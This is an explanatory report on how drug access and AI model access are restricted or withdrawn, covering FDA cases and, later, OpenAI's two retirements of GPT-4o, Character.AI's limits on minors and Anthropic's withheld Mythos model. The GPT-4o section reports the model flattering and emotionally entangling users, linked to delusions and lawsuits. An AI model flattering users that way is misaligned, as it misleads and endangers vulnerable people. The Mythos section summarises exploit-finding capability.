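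If CMS had done nothing, the regional contractors that process Medicare's bills would have decided claim by claim. Instead, it opened a national review in July 2021. The following January it proposed to pay only for patients in qualifying trials, and it received thousands of comments. The final rule, which CMS (2022) announced in April, covered Aduhelm and any later antibody drug that targets amyloid. It set two levels of coverage:

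- For a drug with accelerated approval, Medicare would pay only for patients in randomised trials.
- For a drug with traditional approval, it would also pay for patients in other approved studies, including registries that collect data during ordinary care.

The FDA's approval made Aduhelm legal to sell, but few retired people could pay for it without Medicare, which restricted coverage ten months later. Few patients had started the drug by then, so there was no large group of users to fight for it. Biogen gave up Aduhelm in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so the FDA never had to force the drug off the market.

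Patient groups objected strongly. The Alliance for Aging Research's *CMS Coverage Determination Harms Patients, Sets Troublesome Precedent* (2022) argued that people who had paid into Medicare throughout their working lives deserved better. Under the rule, a rich patient could still buy the drug, while a poorer one had to find a trial, perhaps far from home, and might receive a placebo. The rule also restricted future drugs in the class before anyone knew how well they worked.

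The second level of coverage partly addressed that last complaint. A similar drug, lecanemab, received traditional approval in July 2023 after a trial found that it modestly slowed patients' decline. Medicare then began to pay for it if the patient's doctor contributed data to a registry. Medicare loosened the restriction because the evidence had improved, so the change does not count as erosion.

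Medicare also had an advantage over the FDA in judging Aduhelm, because it had no earlier approval to defend. Herder proposes a new body, independent of both the FDA and industry, that would design confirmatory studies and decide from the results which accelerated approvals should stand. A payer can serve as an independent check only when the product is expensive and most users depend on the same insurer, so Medicare could not have stopped people from buying saccharin.

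### What happens when nobody acts

The five cases differ in what happens to patients' access if the company and the authorities do nothing. The times in the last column start from different events, so they can't be used to rank the cases.

| Drug | If nobody acts | What ended or limited access | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makena | It stays on sale | FDA order | 49 months from the failed trial |
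| Avastin for breast cancer | The use stays approved | FDA order | 11 months from the FDA's proposal |
| Translarna | Permission lapses unless the company applies to renew it, but continues while an application is pending | Commission's refusal to renew | 14 months from the committee's opinion of January 2024 |
| Relyvrio | It stays on sale | The company's own decision | 27 days from the failed trial to the announcement |
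| Aduhelm | Contractors decide each claim; under the 2022 rule, Medicare does not pay outside trials | Medicare's refusal to pay | 10 months from approval to the final rule |

A company that profits while a dispute is unresolved has a reason to prolong it. AMAG sold $387 million of Makena in 2017, or about $32 million a month. Generic competition later reduced that figure, but the company still had little reason to hurry. Medicare's rule gave Biogen the opposite incentive, because Biogen could not reach most of its customers until it produced better evidence.

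A strict expiry date would put similar pressure on a company, but patients could lose a useful drug because officials were slow. Europe avoids this by extending the permission while a renewal is pending, so the company gains from every extra round of review.

Companies and regulators can also stop new patients from starting a drug while letting current patients continue, as Amylyx did and as EU law lets member countries do. This is safer for a drug that seems useless than for one that is doing serious harm. It protects patients who already depend on the drug, and their number falls over time. By contrast, doctors could keep starting new patients on Makena until the day of the FDA's order.

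## Duchenne and Huntington's families and the FDA's leadership, 2016 to 2026

The FDA took more than four years to withdraw Makena, partly because its procedures gave the company so many chances to argue. The agency can act much faster when one senior official decides, and that official can overrule the staff who reviewed the drug. Patients and companies then have one person to persuade, or to campaign against, because the government can replace that official. This mattered in disputes over two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and one for Huntington's disease.

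### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to make cells skip a faulty stretch of the dystrophin gene so they can produce a shortened version of the protein. The drug suits about 13 per cent of patients.

Sarepta based its application mainly on a trial of 12 boys. For 24 weeks, eight took eteplirsen and four took a placebo, then all 12 took the drug. This left no placebo group, so Sarepta compared the 12 with untreated boys from European patient registries. After three years, the treated boys could walk about 150 metres further in six minutes than the untreated boys.

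The FDA's reviewers did not trust this comparison. How far a boy walks in six minutes depends partly on how hard he tries, and a boy who knows he is taking a promising drug may try harder. The laboratory evidence was also weak. After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys' muscles contained on average 0.9 per cent of the normal amount of dystrophin.

In April 2016 more than 50 people spoke at the public session of an FDA advisory committee meeting on eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne, and nearly all wanted it approved. The committee voted 7–6 that the dystrophin results did not justify accelerated approval, and 7–3, with three abstentions, that the trial had not shown the drug to be effective. Sarepta then produced measurements from a second trial, in which average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal over 48 weeks.

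Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, granted accelerated approval that September against her reviewers' advice. She judged that even a small rise in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help boys with a fatal disease. Ellis Unger, one of the senior officials she had overruled, appealed to an internal board and called eteplirsen "a scientifically elegant placebo". The commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand. According to the appeal papers, Woodcock also worried about Sarepta's finances, because without an approval the company might not have had the money to develop this drug and others like it. Nobody can tell how much the families influenced her, because the reasons she gave for the approval were scientific.

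The FDA required Sarepta to run a randomised confirmatory trial of eteplirsen and report the results by 2021. The trial was still running at the deadline, and by the end of 2025 the drug had been on sale for nine years without a confirmatory result. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a confirmatory trial of two sister drugs, which the FDA had also approved because they raised dystrophin slightly, had missed its main goal. This result makes Woodcock's assumption about small amounts of dystrophin harder to defend, although the trial did not test eteplirsen. European regulators refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018.

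### How Elevidys won approval

Sarepta's next Duchenne treatment, Elevidys, is a gene therapy that uses a modified virus to deliver a shortened dystrophin gene. It is given as a single infusion and costs more than $3 million. A placebo-controlled trial of 41 boys found no clear improvement in movement, although the youngest seemed to do better. An advisory committee supported approval by 8–6, but the FDA's reviewers opposed it. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre that reviews gene therapies and vaccines, granted Elevidys accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds who could walk.

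Results later that year showed that a larger trial, of 125 boys, had missed its main endpoint. After a year, boys who received Elevidys did 0.65 points better on a 34-point movement scale than boys on a placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. They did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor. Marks relied on those measures in June 2024, when he overruled his staff again and extended the approval to all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. For patients who could not walk, the approval was conditional on a further trial.

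An ineffective gene therapy can waste a patient's money and also limit his later treatment. A boy who receives Elevidys develops antibodies to the virus that delivers it, and these will probably prevent him from receiving a better gene therapy that uses a similar virus.

### July 2025

Marks left the FDA in the spring of 2025 after a dispute with the health secretary about vaccines. His successor was Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who had often criticised the agency for approving drugs on mixed evidence. By the end of June two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta had stopped shipping the treatment for patients who could not walk, and the FDA had announced an investigation. The trade magazine The Medicine Maker has reconstructed the weeks that followed.

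On 16 July Sarepta announced that Elevidys would carry the FDA's strongest type of warning, about liver failure. News then emerged that a 51-year-old man had died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same virus but was for a different muscle disease.

On 18 July the FDA halted Sarepta's trials for that disease and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused to stop supplying patients who could walk. In a letter to families, Sarepta (2025) said it had no new safety information about those patients and argued that the choice of treatment "should remain with patients, families, and their doctors". Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD), a charity for Duchenne families, called reports of the FDA's request "profoundly upsetting" and promised to protect access. PPMD's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025) records that the FDA had also told Sarepta on 18 July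 to limit the approval permanently to patients who could walk.

Sarepta could lawfully refuse because the FDA had only made a request. The agency can suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, but it had not done so.

The patient numbers partly support both sides. Sarepta was right that the danger looked much smaller for patients who could walk, but the numbers could not show that it was negligible. Roche, which sells Elevidys outside the United States, counted more than 900 treated patients, of whom 760 could walk. Of the roughly 140 who could not, two had died of liver failure, or about one in 70. None of the deaths under investigation on 18 July was in a patient who could walk, but if the true risk for those patients were one in 250, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no deaths among 760 of them.

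On 21 July the company agreed to pause all shipments. It said it needed a productive relationship with the FDA, which was reviewing the new warning and had just halted several of the company's trials.

On 25 July the EMA's scientific committee declined to recommend Elevidys for sale in Europe. The same day, the FDA said it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received the treatment. Three days later the agency found the death was unrelated to Elevidys and said Sarepta could resume shipments for patients who could walk. Brazilian health authorities took part in the investigation, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

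The far-right activist Laura Loomer and the former senator Rick Santorum attacked Prasad over his handling of Sarepta. By 30 July he had left the agency, after less than three months in the job. Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025) linked his departure to that campaign. He reportedly said he did not want to be a distraction. He returned to the FDA in August.

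There is fairly good evidence that the controversy forced Prasad out of his job, at least for a few weeks. The evidence that the families contributed is weaker, because his most prominent opponents were political commentators who also attacked his loyalty to the president. His departure cannot explain why shipments resumed, since the FDA had allowed them to resume two days earlier. The finding about the Brazilian boy does not fully explain the resumption either, because the FDA had asked for the halt a week before it announced that investigation, and had cited other deaths. Pressure may have helped to shorten the halt, but nobody has documented that it did.

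Despite the pressure, the FDA permanently restricted Elevidys in November 2025. It added the warning about liver failure and limited the drug to patients aged four and over who can walk, as it had proposed on 18 July. The patients most at risk lost access, and the others had earlier gone without new shipments for about a week.

### Twelve patients and a database

Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that gradually takes away control of movement, thinking and behaviour. About 40,000 Americans have it, and no approved treatment slows it. AMT-130, a gene therapy from the Dutch company uniQure, is designed to reduce production of huntingtin, the protein that causes the damage. Surgeons infuse it deep into the brain in a single operation lasting eight to ten hours.

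uniQure (2025) described two small studies. In the United States, researchers randomly assigned 26 patients to a low dose, a high dose or sham surgery, an imitation operation that delivers no drug. Patients did not know their group for the first 12 months, and four of the ten sham patients later received the drug. In Europe all 13 patients received it, and they knew this from the start.

After the first year, these studies had no untreated group to compare with treated patients. The company therefore used Enroll-HD, a long-running study that follows people with Huntington's without treating them. It applied propensity score matching, in which a statistical model uses characteristics such as age and stage of disease to estimate how likely each person is to belong to the treated group. Researchers compare treated patients with untreated people who have similar scores. The method can balance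 only measured characteristics, so it may miss other differences between people who volunteer for brain surgery and people who do not.

The main measure was a composite score covering movement, thinking and daily life, which falls as the disease advances. In September 2025 uniQure reported results for the 12 high-dose patients it had followed for three years. Their scores had fallen by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 1.52 points in the matched patients. The company called this a 75 per cent slowing of the disease. On a separate scale of everyday function, the slowing was 60 per cent. The 12 low-dose patients showed no similarly clear benefit.

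uniQure planned to apply for accelerated approval early in 2026. In late 2024 the FDA had agreed that a comparison with Enroll-HD could support an application, according to the gene therapy news site CGTLive (2025). But after a meeting with the FDA on 29 October 2025, uniQure (2025) announced on 3 November that the agency no longer seemed to think the data might be adequate, and called this "a drastic change". The company's shares fell by 49 per cent on the day of the announcement.

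Huntington's families responded quickly. By early December petitions asking the FDA to keep to its earlier position had 41,805 signatures, and five patient organisations had issued a joint statement, according to HDBuzz's *UniQure Receives FDA Meeting Minutes on AMT-130 While Community Support Remains Strong*. HDBuzz is a news site written by scientists for people affected by the disease.

### The argument over sham surgery

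The FDA maintained its new position at another meeting in January. According to uniQure (2026), the agency "strongly recommended" a new trial that would randomly assign patients to AMT-130 or sham surgery without telling them which they had received.

On 5 March 2026 an FDA official explained the agency's reasons to reporters on condition of anonymity. He accepted that treated patients had declined 75 per cent less than the Enroll-HD patients but did not think the comparison was fair. He said people in Enroll-HD had never believed they were receiving a treatment, so they could not have had a placebo effect. The treated patients had gone through hours of brain surgery and had good reason to hope, which could have affected the measurements that were subjective.

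*uniQure and FDA Clash Over Regulatory Decision for Huntington's Disease Therapy* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026) reports that the official also pointed to a conflict in the company's results. After one year, treated patients were doing better than the Enroll-HD patients but no better than those who had undergone sham surgery. He asked why the randomised comparison showed no benefit if AMT-130 was already working.

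The randomised comparison may have been too small to detect a benefit. It had only ten sham patients, and HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* points out that this part of the study was meant to test safety. The matched Enroll-HD patients lost about half a point a year on the composite score. Even if AMT-130 slowed the disease by three quarters, the gap after one year would be only about 0.4 points, and random variation among so few patients could hide it. The result therefore doesn't show that the drug failed, but it also doesn't rule out the official's explanation that hope had improved the scores of treated and sham patients alike.

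The best argument against a placebo effect is that the low-dose patients did worse than the high-dose patients, even though they had the same operation and presumably similar hopes. But with only 12 patients at each dose, the low-dose group may have happened to include more people whose disease was advancing quickly.

A sham-controlled trial would answer these questions much better than a database can. But it would put some patients under general anaesthetic for no benefit to themselves, though the official said surgeons would only nick their scalps, not drill into their skulls. The control patients would have to go without AMT-130, and probably without other experimental treatments, for several years while their disease progressed. It would be reasonable for a family to refuse those terms and for the FDA to doubt a result from 12 patients who knew they had been treated.

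The official also called AMT-130 a failed therapy. He accused uniQure of lying about its dealings with the agency, according to *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands*, an analysis by the regulatory news service AgencyIQ. The company said his comments were incomplete or wrong. The official denied that the FDA had promised to accept the database comparison, and said it never gives such assurances before seeing the results. By uniQure's own account, the agency had said in 2024 only that the data "may" serve as the main basis for an application, which left the FDA free to find them inadequate. But the agency had known since then that the comparison group would come from a database, so it could have objected to that much earlier.

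### What changed between March and June

On 6 March, the day after the call, the Wall Street Journal reported that Prasad would leave the FDA in April. AgencyIQ noted that the anonymous official had described a career like Prasad's, but could not confirm that they were the same person. Martin Makary, the commissioner, resigned on 12 May. On 17 June uniQure announced that the FDA would accept the three-year results as the main basis for an application after all, provided the company and the agency first agreed on a confirmatory trial. The FDA was now willing to consider a trial without sham surgery.

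The order of events suggests that the new leaders were more lenient. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) reports that some analysts thought so. New trial results cannot explain the change, because the FDA accepted the same three-year analysis that it had rejected in March. But neither the agency nor the company has said publicly why the FDA changed its position. HDBuzz's *The Other Shoe Drops*, which celebrated the decision, mentions both the families' campaign and the changes in leadership but says that the reason is unclear. The company told families that their voices had been "vital in keeping the patient perspective at the forefront" of the discussions, but it did not say that they changed the outcome, and it had good reason to thank its supporters in any case.

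Senators had also put pressure on the FDA. At a hearing in February, Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand criticised its handling of drugs for rare diseases, and Gillibrand accused it of changing its position on trial design "at the last minute". In March, Ron Johnson complained that Makary was "saying all the right things" while officials below him kept refusing.

Makary's own departure seems to have had another cause. *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (Jewett, 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that he left because he opposed the administration's decision to authorise fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief* (Perrone and Kim, 2026) reports that health industry executives had complained about him for months, but so had anti-abortion activists and vaping lobbyists. His resignation may therefore have helped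 Huntington's families without being a response to them. The reason for Prasad's second departure is less clear. Shares in uniQure and two other companies with disputed treatments rose by more than 10 per cent on the news, but that shows only what investors expected to happen next.

Prasad and Makary were also lenient at times, so it would be too simple to call them strict and their successors lenient. In February they had made one main trial the FDA's default requirement for approval. The agency also reversed itself while both were in office. It refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine, then agreed to do so soon after the company publicised the dispute. In July 2025 it rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment, whose main trial had no comparison group, and three months later it accepted a new application for it.

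Whether the FDA's change on AMT-130 counts as erosion depends on the starting point. Measured from March 2026, it fits the definition, because by June the agency had dropped its demand for a sham-controlled trial before any application, without new evidence that the treatment was safe or effective. But this only returned the FDA to its position in late 2024. The agency also gave up only a condition for applying. AMT-130 is still not on sale, and the FDA can still refuse to approve it.

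Frequent reversals make both the FDA's approvals and its refusals harder to trust. If a refusal may be reversed once the official who made it leaves, a company has less reason to start an expensive trial and more reason to wait or campaign. AgencyIQ expected more companies to challenge the agency publicly after Moderna succeeded. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer work for many years, argued for making the agency less political so that its standards would not change with each administration. A committee made the European decision on Elevidys, so that decision is harder to change by removing one person.

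Clear published standards could also reduce the influence of individual officials. In October 2026 the FDA announced a framework to make its reviews of rare-disease drugs more flexible. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that one analyst thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". That will depend on whether the FDA's next leaders keep to the framework.

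### The fourth year

The company submitted its application on 2 September 2026 and published four-year results on 29 September, too late to include in the application. The table combines figures from its 2025 announcement and the new one (uniQure, 2026). A fall in either score means the disease has advanced.

| High-dose patients | After 36 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score, treated | −0.38 | −0.90 |
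| Composite score, matched patients | −1.52 | −1.61 |
| Slowing on composite score | 75% (p = 0.003) | 44% (p = 0.144) |
| Everyday function, treated | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Everyday function, matched patients | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| Slowing on everyday function | 60% (p = 0.033) | 61% (p = 0.008) |

The main result for uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy was no longer statistically significant. The company's shares opened 41 per cent lower, though analysts remained optimistic about approval (Taylor, 2026, *uniQure stock crashes as Huntington’s gene therapy data weaken*).

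The company blamed the comparison group. By the fourth year, 53 per cent of the data for the matched patients were missing. Those who had left Enroll-HD had been declining faster than those who stayed, so the remaining patients would look healthier than untreated people usually are. The company's updated data support this explanation. Matched patients lost about 0.46 points a year over the first three years but only about 0.2 in the fourth, and Huntington's does not normally slow down. When uniQure used its earlier version of the database, the treatment appeared to slow the disease by 54 per cent, which was statistically significant. But the company chose that analysis after seeing the results, which makes it less convincing.

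Missing data from untreated patients cannot explain the treated patients' decline in the fourth year. Their composite score fell by about half a point, roughly what matched untreated patients had lost in an average year before that. The benefit may be wearing off, or a few patients may have had a bad year, which would shift the average a lot in a group of 12. More encouragingly, their everyday function hardly changed. The company also reported that high-dose patients were still doing better than low-dose patients, by about one point on the composite score. Part of that gap exists because the low-dose patients had lost 1.94 points, more than the untreated patients matched to the high-dose group.

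The results also show why a database can be a poor substitute for a control group. Researchers running their own trial can work to keep untreated patients in it, but uniQure had to use whatever data Enroll-HD had collected.

AMT-130 has risks besides those of surgery. Five high-dose patients had serious inflammation of the nervous system related to the treatment, and all five recovered.

The FDA accepted the application for a faster review and set a target decision date of 1 May 2027. It tentatively plans to consult an advisory committee first, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. The company expects to start screening patients for the confirmatory trial before the end of 2026. About 200 people will take part. Two thirds will receive AMT-130 and the rest ordinary care, and researchers will compare the two groups' everyday function over three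 years.

This design solves some of the database's problems, because researchers will follow both groups in the same way and at the same time. The placebo problem remains, because everyone will know who has had surgery. And if the FDA approves AMT-130 in May 2027, patients in the ordinary-care group could leave to get the treatment elsewhere, as the committee feared in the Makena case. Starting the trial before approval helps only if enough patients in that group stay for three years. If the trial fails, the FDA can stop new operations, but people who have already received AMT-130 cannot have it removed.

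## OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o

A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers far more easily than a doctor can undo a gene therapy. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026, and this time protests did not bring it back.

OpenAI gave product reasons both times. It said it had a newer model, and in 2026 it added that hardly anyone still used GPT-4o. The episode is therefore mainly evidence about whether a company can take away a model that people depend on. It is not a pure case of containment, although there were serious worries about GPT-4o's safety.

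### Why people liked GPT-4o, and why it caused concern

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could work with text, images and sound, in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Its warm manner came partly from its training. Researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the ones those users preferred, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. This method can reward flattery as well as usefulness, because people often like to hear that they are right.

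Some users thought the model had saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain. But an update in April 2025 made the model's flattery absurd. When a user asked whether he was one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that he might be close. OpenAI withdrew the update, but the earlier version still flattered people. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites New York Times reporting that an internal team had warned about the problem and that managers overrode it because they prioritized user engagement.

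Doctors linked GPT-4o to psychotic delusions. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. More suits followed in November, and a plaintiffs' lawyer accused the company of designing the model "to emotionally entangle users" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 a judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so no trial had yet tested these claims.

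The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, and most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default for so long that it would probably appear in most cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

### The first removal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025. Users lost access to them when their accounts received the new model, GPT-5, and their old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the company wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models. OpenAI had recently admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but the release notes Willison quotes give no safety reason for the removal.

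Complaints filled Reddit within hours, some from people who had built their work around GPT-4o and others from people who felt they had lost a friend. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers and that the company "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". Four days later it was back in the model menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also called the sudden withdrawal a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, which argued that users deserve at least several months' warning unless a model could cause a catastrophe.

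The protesters' victory was only partial. People who used ChatGPT without paying, by far the larger group, never got GPT-4o back.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Removing adverts and exact duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and settled on ten codes, such as grief or reliance on the model for work. Each then coded every post and could give a post several codes. Their coding agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

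About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, about 13 per cent expressed reliance on it for work or similar tasks, and about 6 per cent expressed both. Fifty-nine per cent of the posts fitted none of the codes, and about two thirds of the rest expressed attachment. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional described losing the model without notice as a huge blow to business.

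Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into a campaign. In a word search, 28 per cent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The two groups showed no clear difference in expressions of grief. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", about half made claims about rights. That group is very small, and people who write "forced" may be more inclined to write about rights anyway.

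The percentages are shares of posts, and the average account contributed almost four, so a few prolific users could have shifted the results. Everyone in the sample had chosen to use a campaign hashtag, so the study cannot show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model. The results also depend on the language of the posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which used a small sample from the same period, found attachment in 78 per cent of Japanese posts and 38 per cent of English ones.

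Work and attachment may also be harder to separate than the codes suggest. In OpenAI research on how ChatGPT affects its users, conversations about impersonal subjects tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users.

### A safeguard that survived the protests

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a restriction that does count as containment. It announced that ChatGPT could switch sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, later confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. GPT-4o's supporters started another petition, asking the company to stop replacing the model without telling them.

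Turley explained that the switching was a safety measure, and OpenAI kept it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The company had reversed its retirement of the whole model within a day. Perhaps the safeguard was easier to defend than the retirement because subscribers could still use GPT-4o for everything else.

GPT-4o's supporters kept pressing OpenAI, and at a public question session in late October, questions about the model outnumbered all others. Altman said that the model was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being.

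### The second removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and liked its warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to the company.

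The 0.1 per cent figure was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the option. The Journal pointed out that even 0.1 per cent could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

Safety also played a part, according to people briefed on the decision. They told the Journal that officials had found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. These sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Altman had said in October.

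A petition to keep the model began in April 2025 and passed 20,000 signatures after the announcement. It had 21,900 shortly after the removal, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes, but the company did not reverse its decision.

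According to VentureBeat, one critic argued that the campaign was evidence of the danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. A chatbot's persuasiveness might well help turn users into defenders but, as with saccharin, a strong campaign does not show that the product is harmful.

### What access remained

OpenAI had not returned GPT-4o to ChatGPT by October 2026, when 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on the petition. Some access outlasted the February removal. Business and education customers kept the model inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use some versions through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other companies' software, but the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT closed on 17 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in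 *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun to build substitutes.

OpenAI will shut down the last two general-purpose versions of GPT-4o in its API on 14 January 2027, according to its schedule for developers. It gave three months' notice, although it currently promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

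Campaigners have meanwhile asked for less than full restoration. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) proposed a paid add-on with a daily limit. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. The coalition noted that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. Those ratings do not cover flattery or emotional dependence, the subjects of the lawsuits, and OpenAI could not recall the weights after publishing them.

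### Why the second attempt succeeded

Several things had changed between the two removals:

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Users affected | Everyone on the default model | Subscribers who still selected it |
| Substitute | GPT-5, newly released | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Lawsuits | First suits filed that month | 13 before one California court |
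| Result | Restored to paying users within days | Not restored to ChatGPT |

A weaker protest probably doesn't explain the different outcomes of the two attempts. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February removal. But the hashtag was new in August and much of the early anger was on Reddit, so the count may understate the first protest. The campaigners' own document also cites an analysis of the same number of posts, which suggests that the data are not fully independent of the movement.

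The fifteen days' notice probably helped people who used GPT-4o for work, because they could test a replacement before OpenAI withdrew the old model. But it was far shorter than the several months Platformer had recommended, and it also gave opponents time to organise.

It is harder to judge whether the newer models were good substitutes. Wu found that 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o complained that nothing equivalent existed. People who were happy with GPT-5.2 had no reason to post under that hashtag, so we can infer little about them from this figure. Use of GPT-4o fell, but some people may have stayed with whatever model ChatGPT offered first.

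The fall in use is the best-supported explanation, because Altman had said in August that usage would decide how long the model stayed, and OpenAI cited usage when it removed GPT-4o. The company had helped cause that fall by restoring GPT-4o only to subscribers and making another model the default. This kept the most determined users satisfied while everyone else moved on, so the second removal affected a much smaller group.

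Legal risk may have added to the pressure. Plaintiffs' lawyers credit their lawsuits with forcing OpenAI to act, though they have an interest in thinking so. A judge brought 13 cases together on 30 January, the day after the announcement, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order therefore cannot have prompted the announcement, but OpenAI already knew about the suits. Retiring the model could prevent new injuries, but OpenAI would still be liable for any it had already caused. In April a woman sued over a stalker who had allegedly used GPT-4o to produce false psychological reports about her (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)).

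### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, restricted access explicitly for safety. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first and less later, according to Fortune (2025). They could still make videos and stories with the characters.

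The change affected about 10 per cent of Character.AI's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It therefore acted while the danger was still uncertain. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the ban took effect on time.

Withdrawing the chatbots also carried risks. A Berkeley bioethics professor warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that losing them might lead some children to harm themselves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users wanted stronger protection for minors but thought a total ban would also take away comfort and creative play.

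The company faced less organised opposition than OpenAI did, perhaps because child-safety advocates, who might have spoken for the teenagers, had praised the ban. Teenagers also had an easier way around the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes age checks that a user could pass with a false birth date, and cites anecdotal evidence that minors still got in. The ban is still in place, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many teenagers it keeps out.

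## The restricted release and June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

OpenAI and Character.AI restricted products that people were already using. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public from the start. In June it released a version with stronger safeguards to everyone, and three days later a US government order took that version offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had chosen the first restriction and could end it at any time, but it opposed the second, which only the government could lift.

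### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

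Defenders can use the same skill to repair a flaw before an attacker finds it, so Anthropic gave them the model first. Project Glasswing began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity. By June they had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Mythos was therefore a useful but untrusted system, and Glasswing was an example of trusted access.

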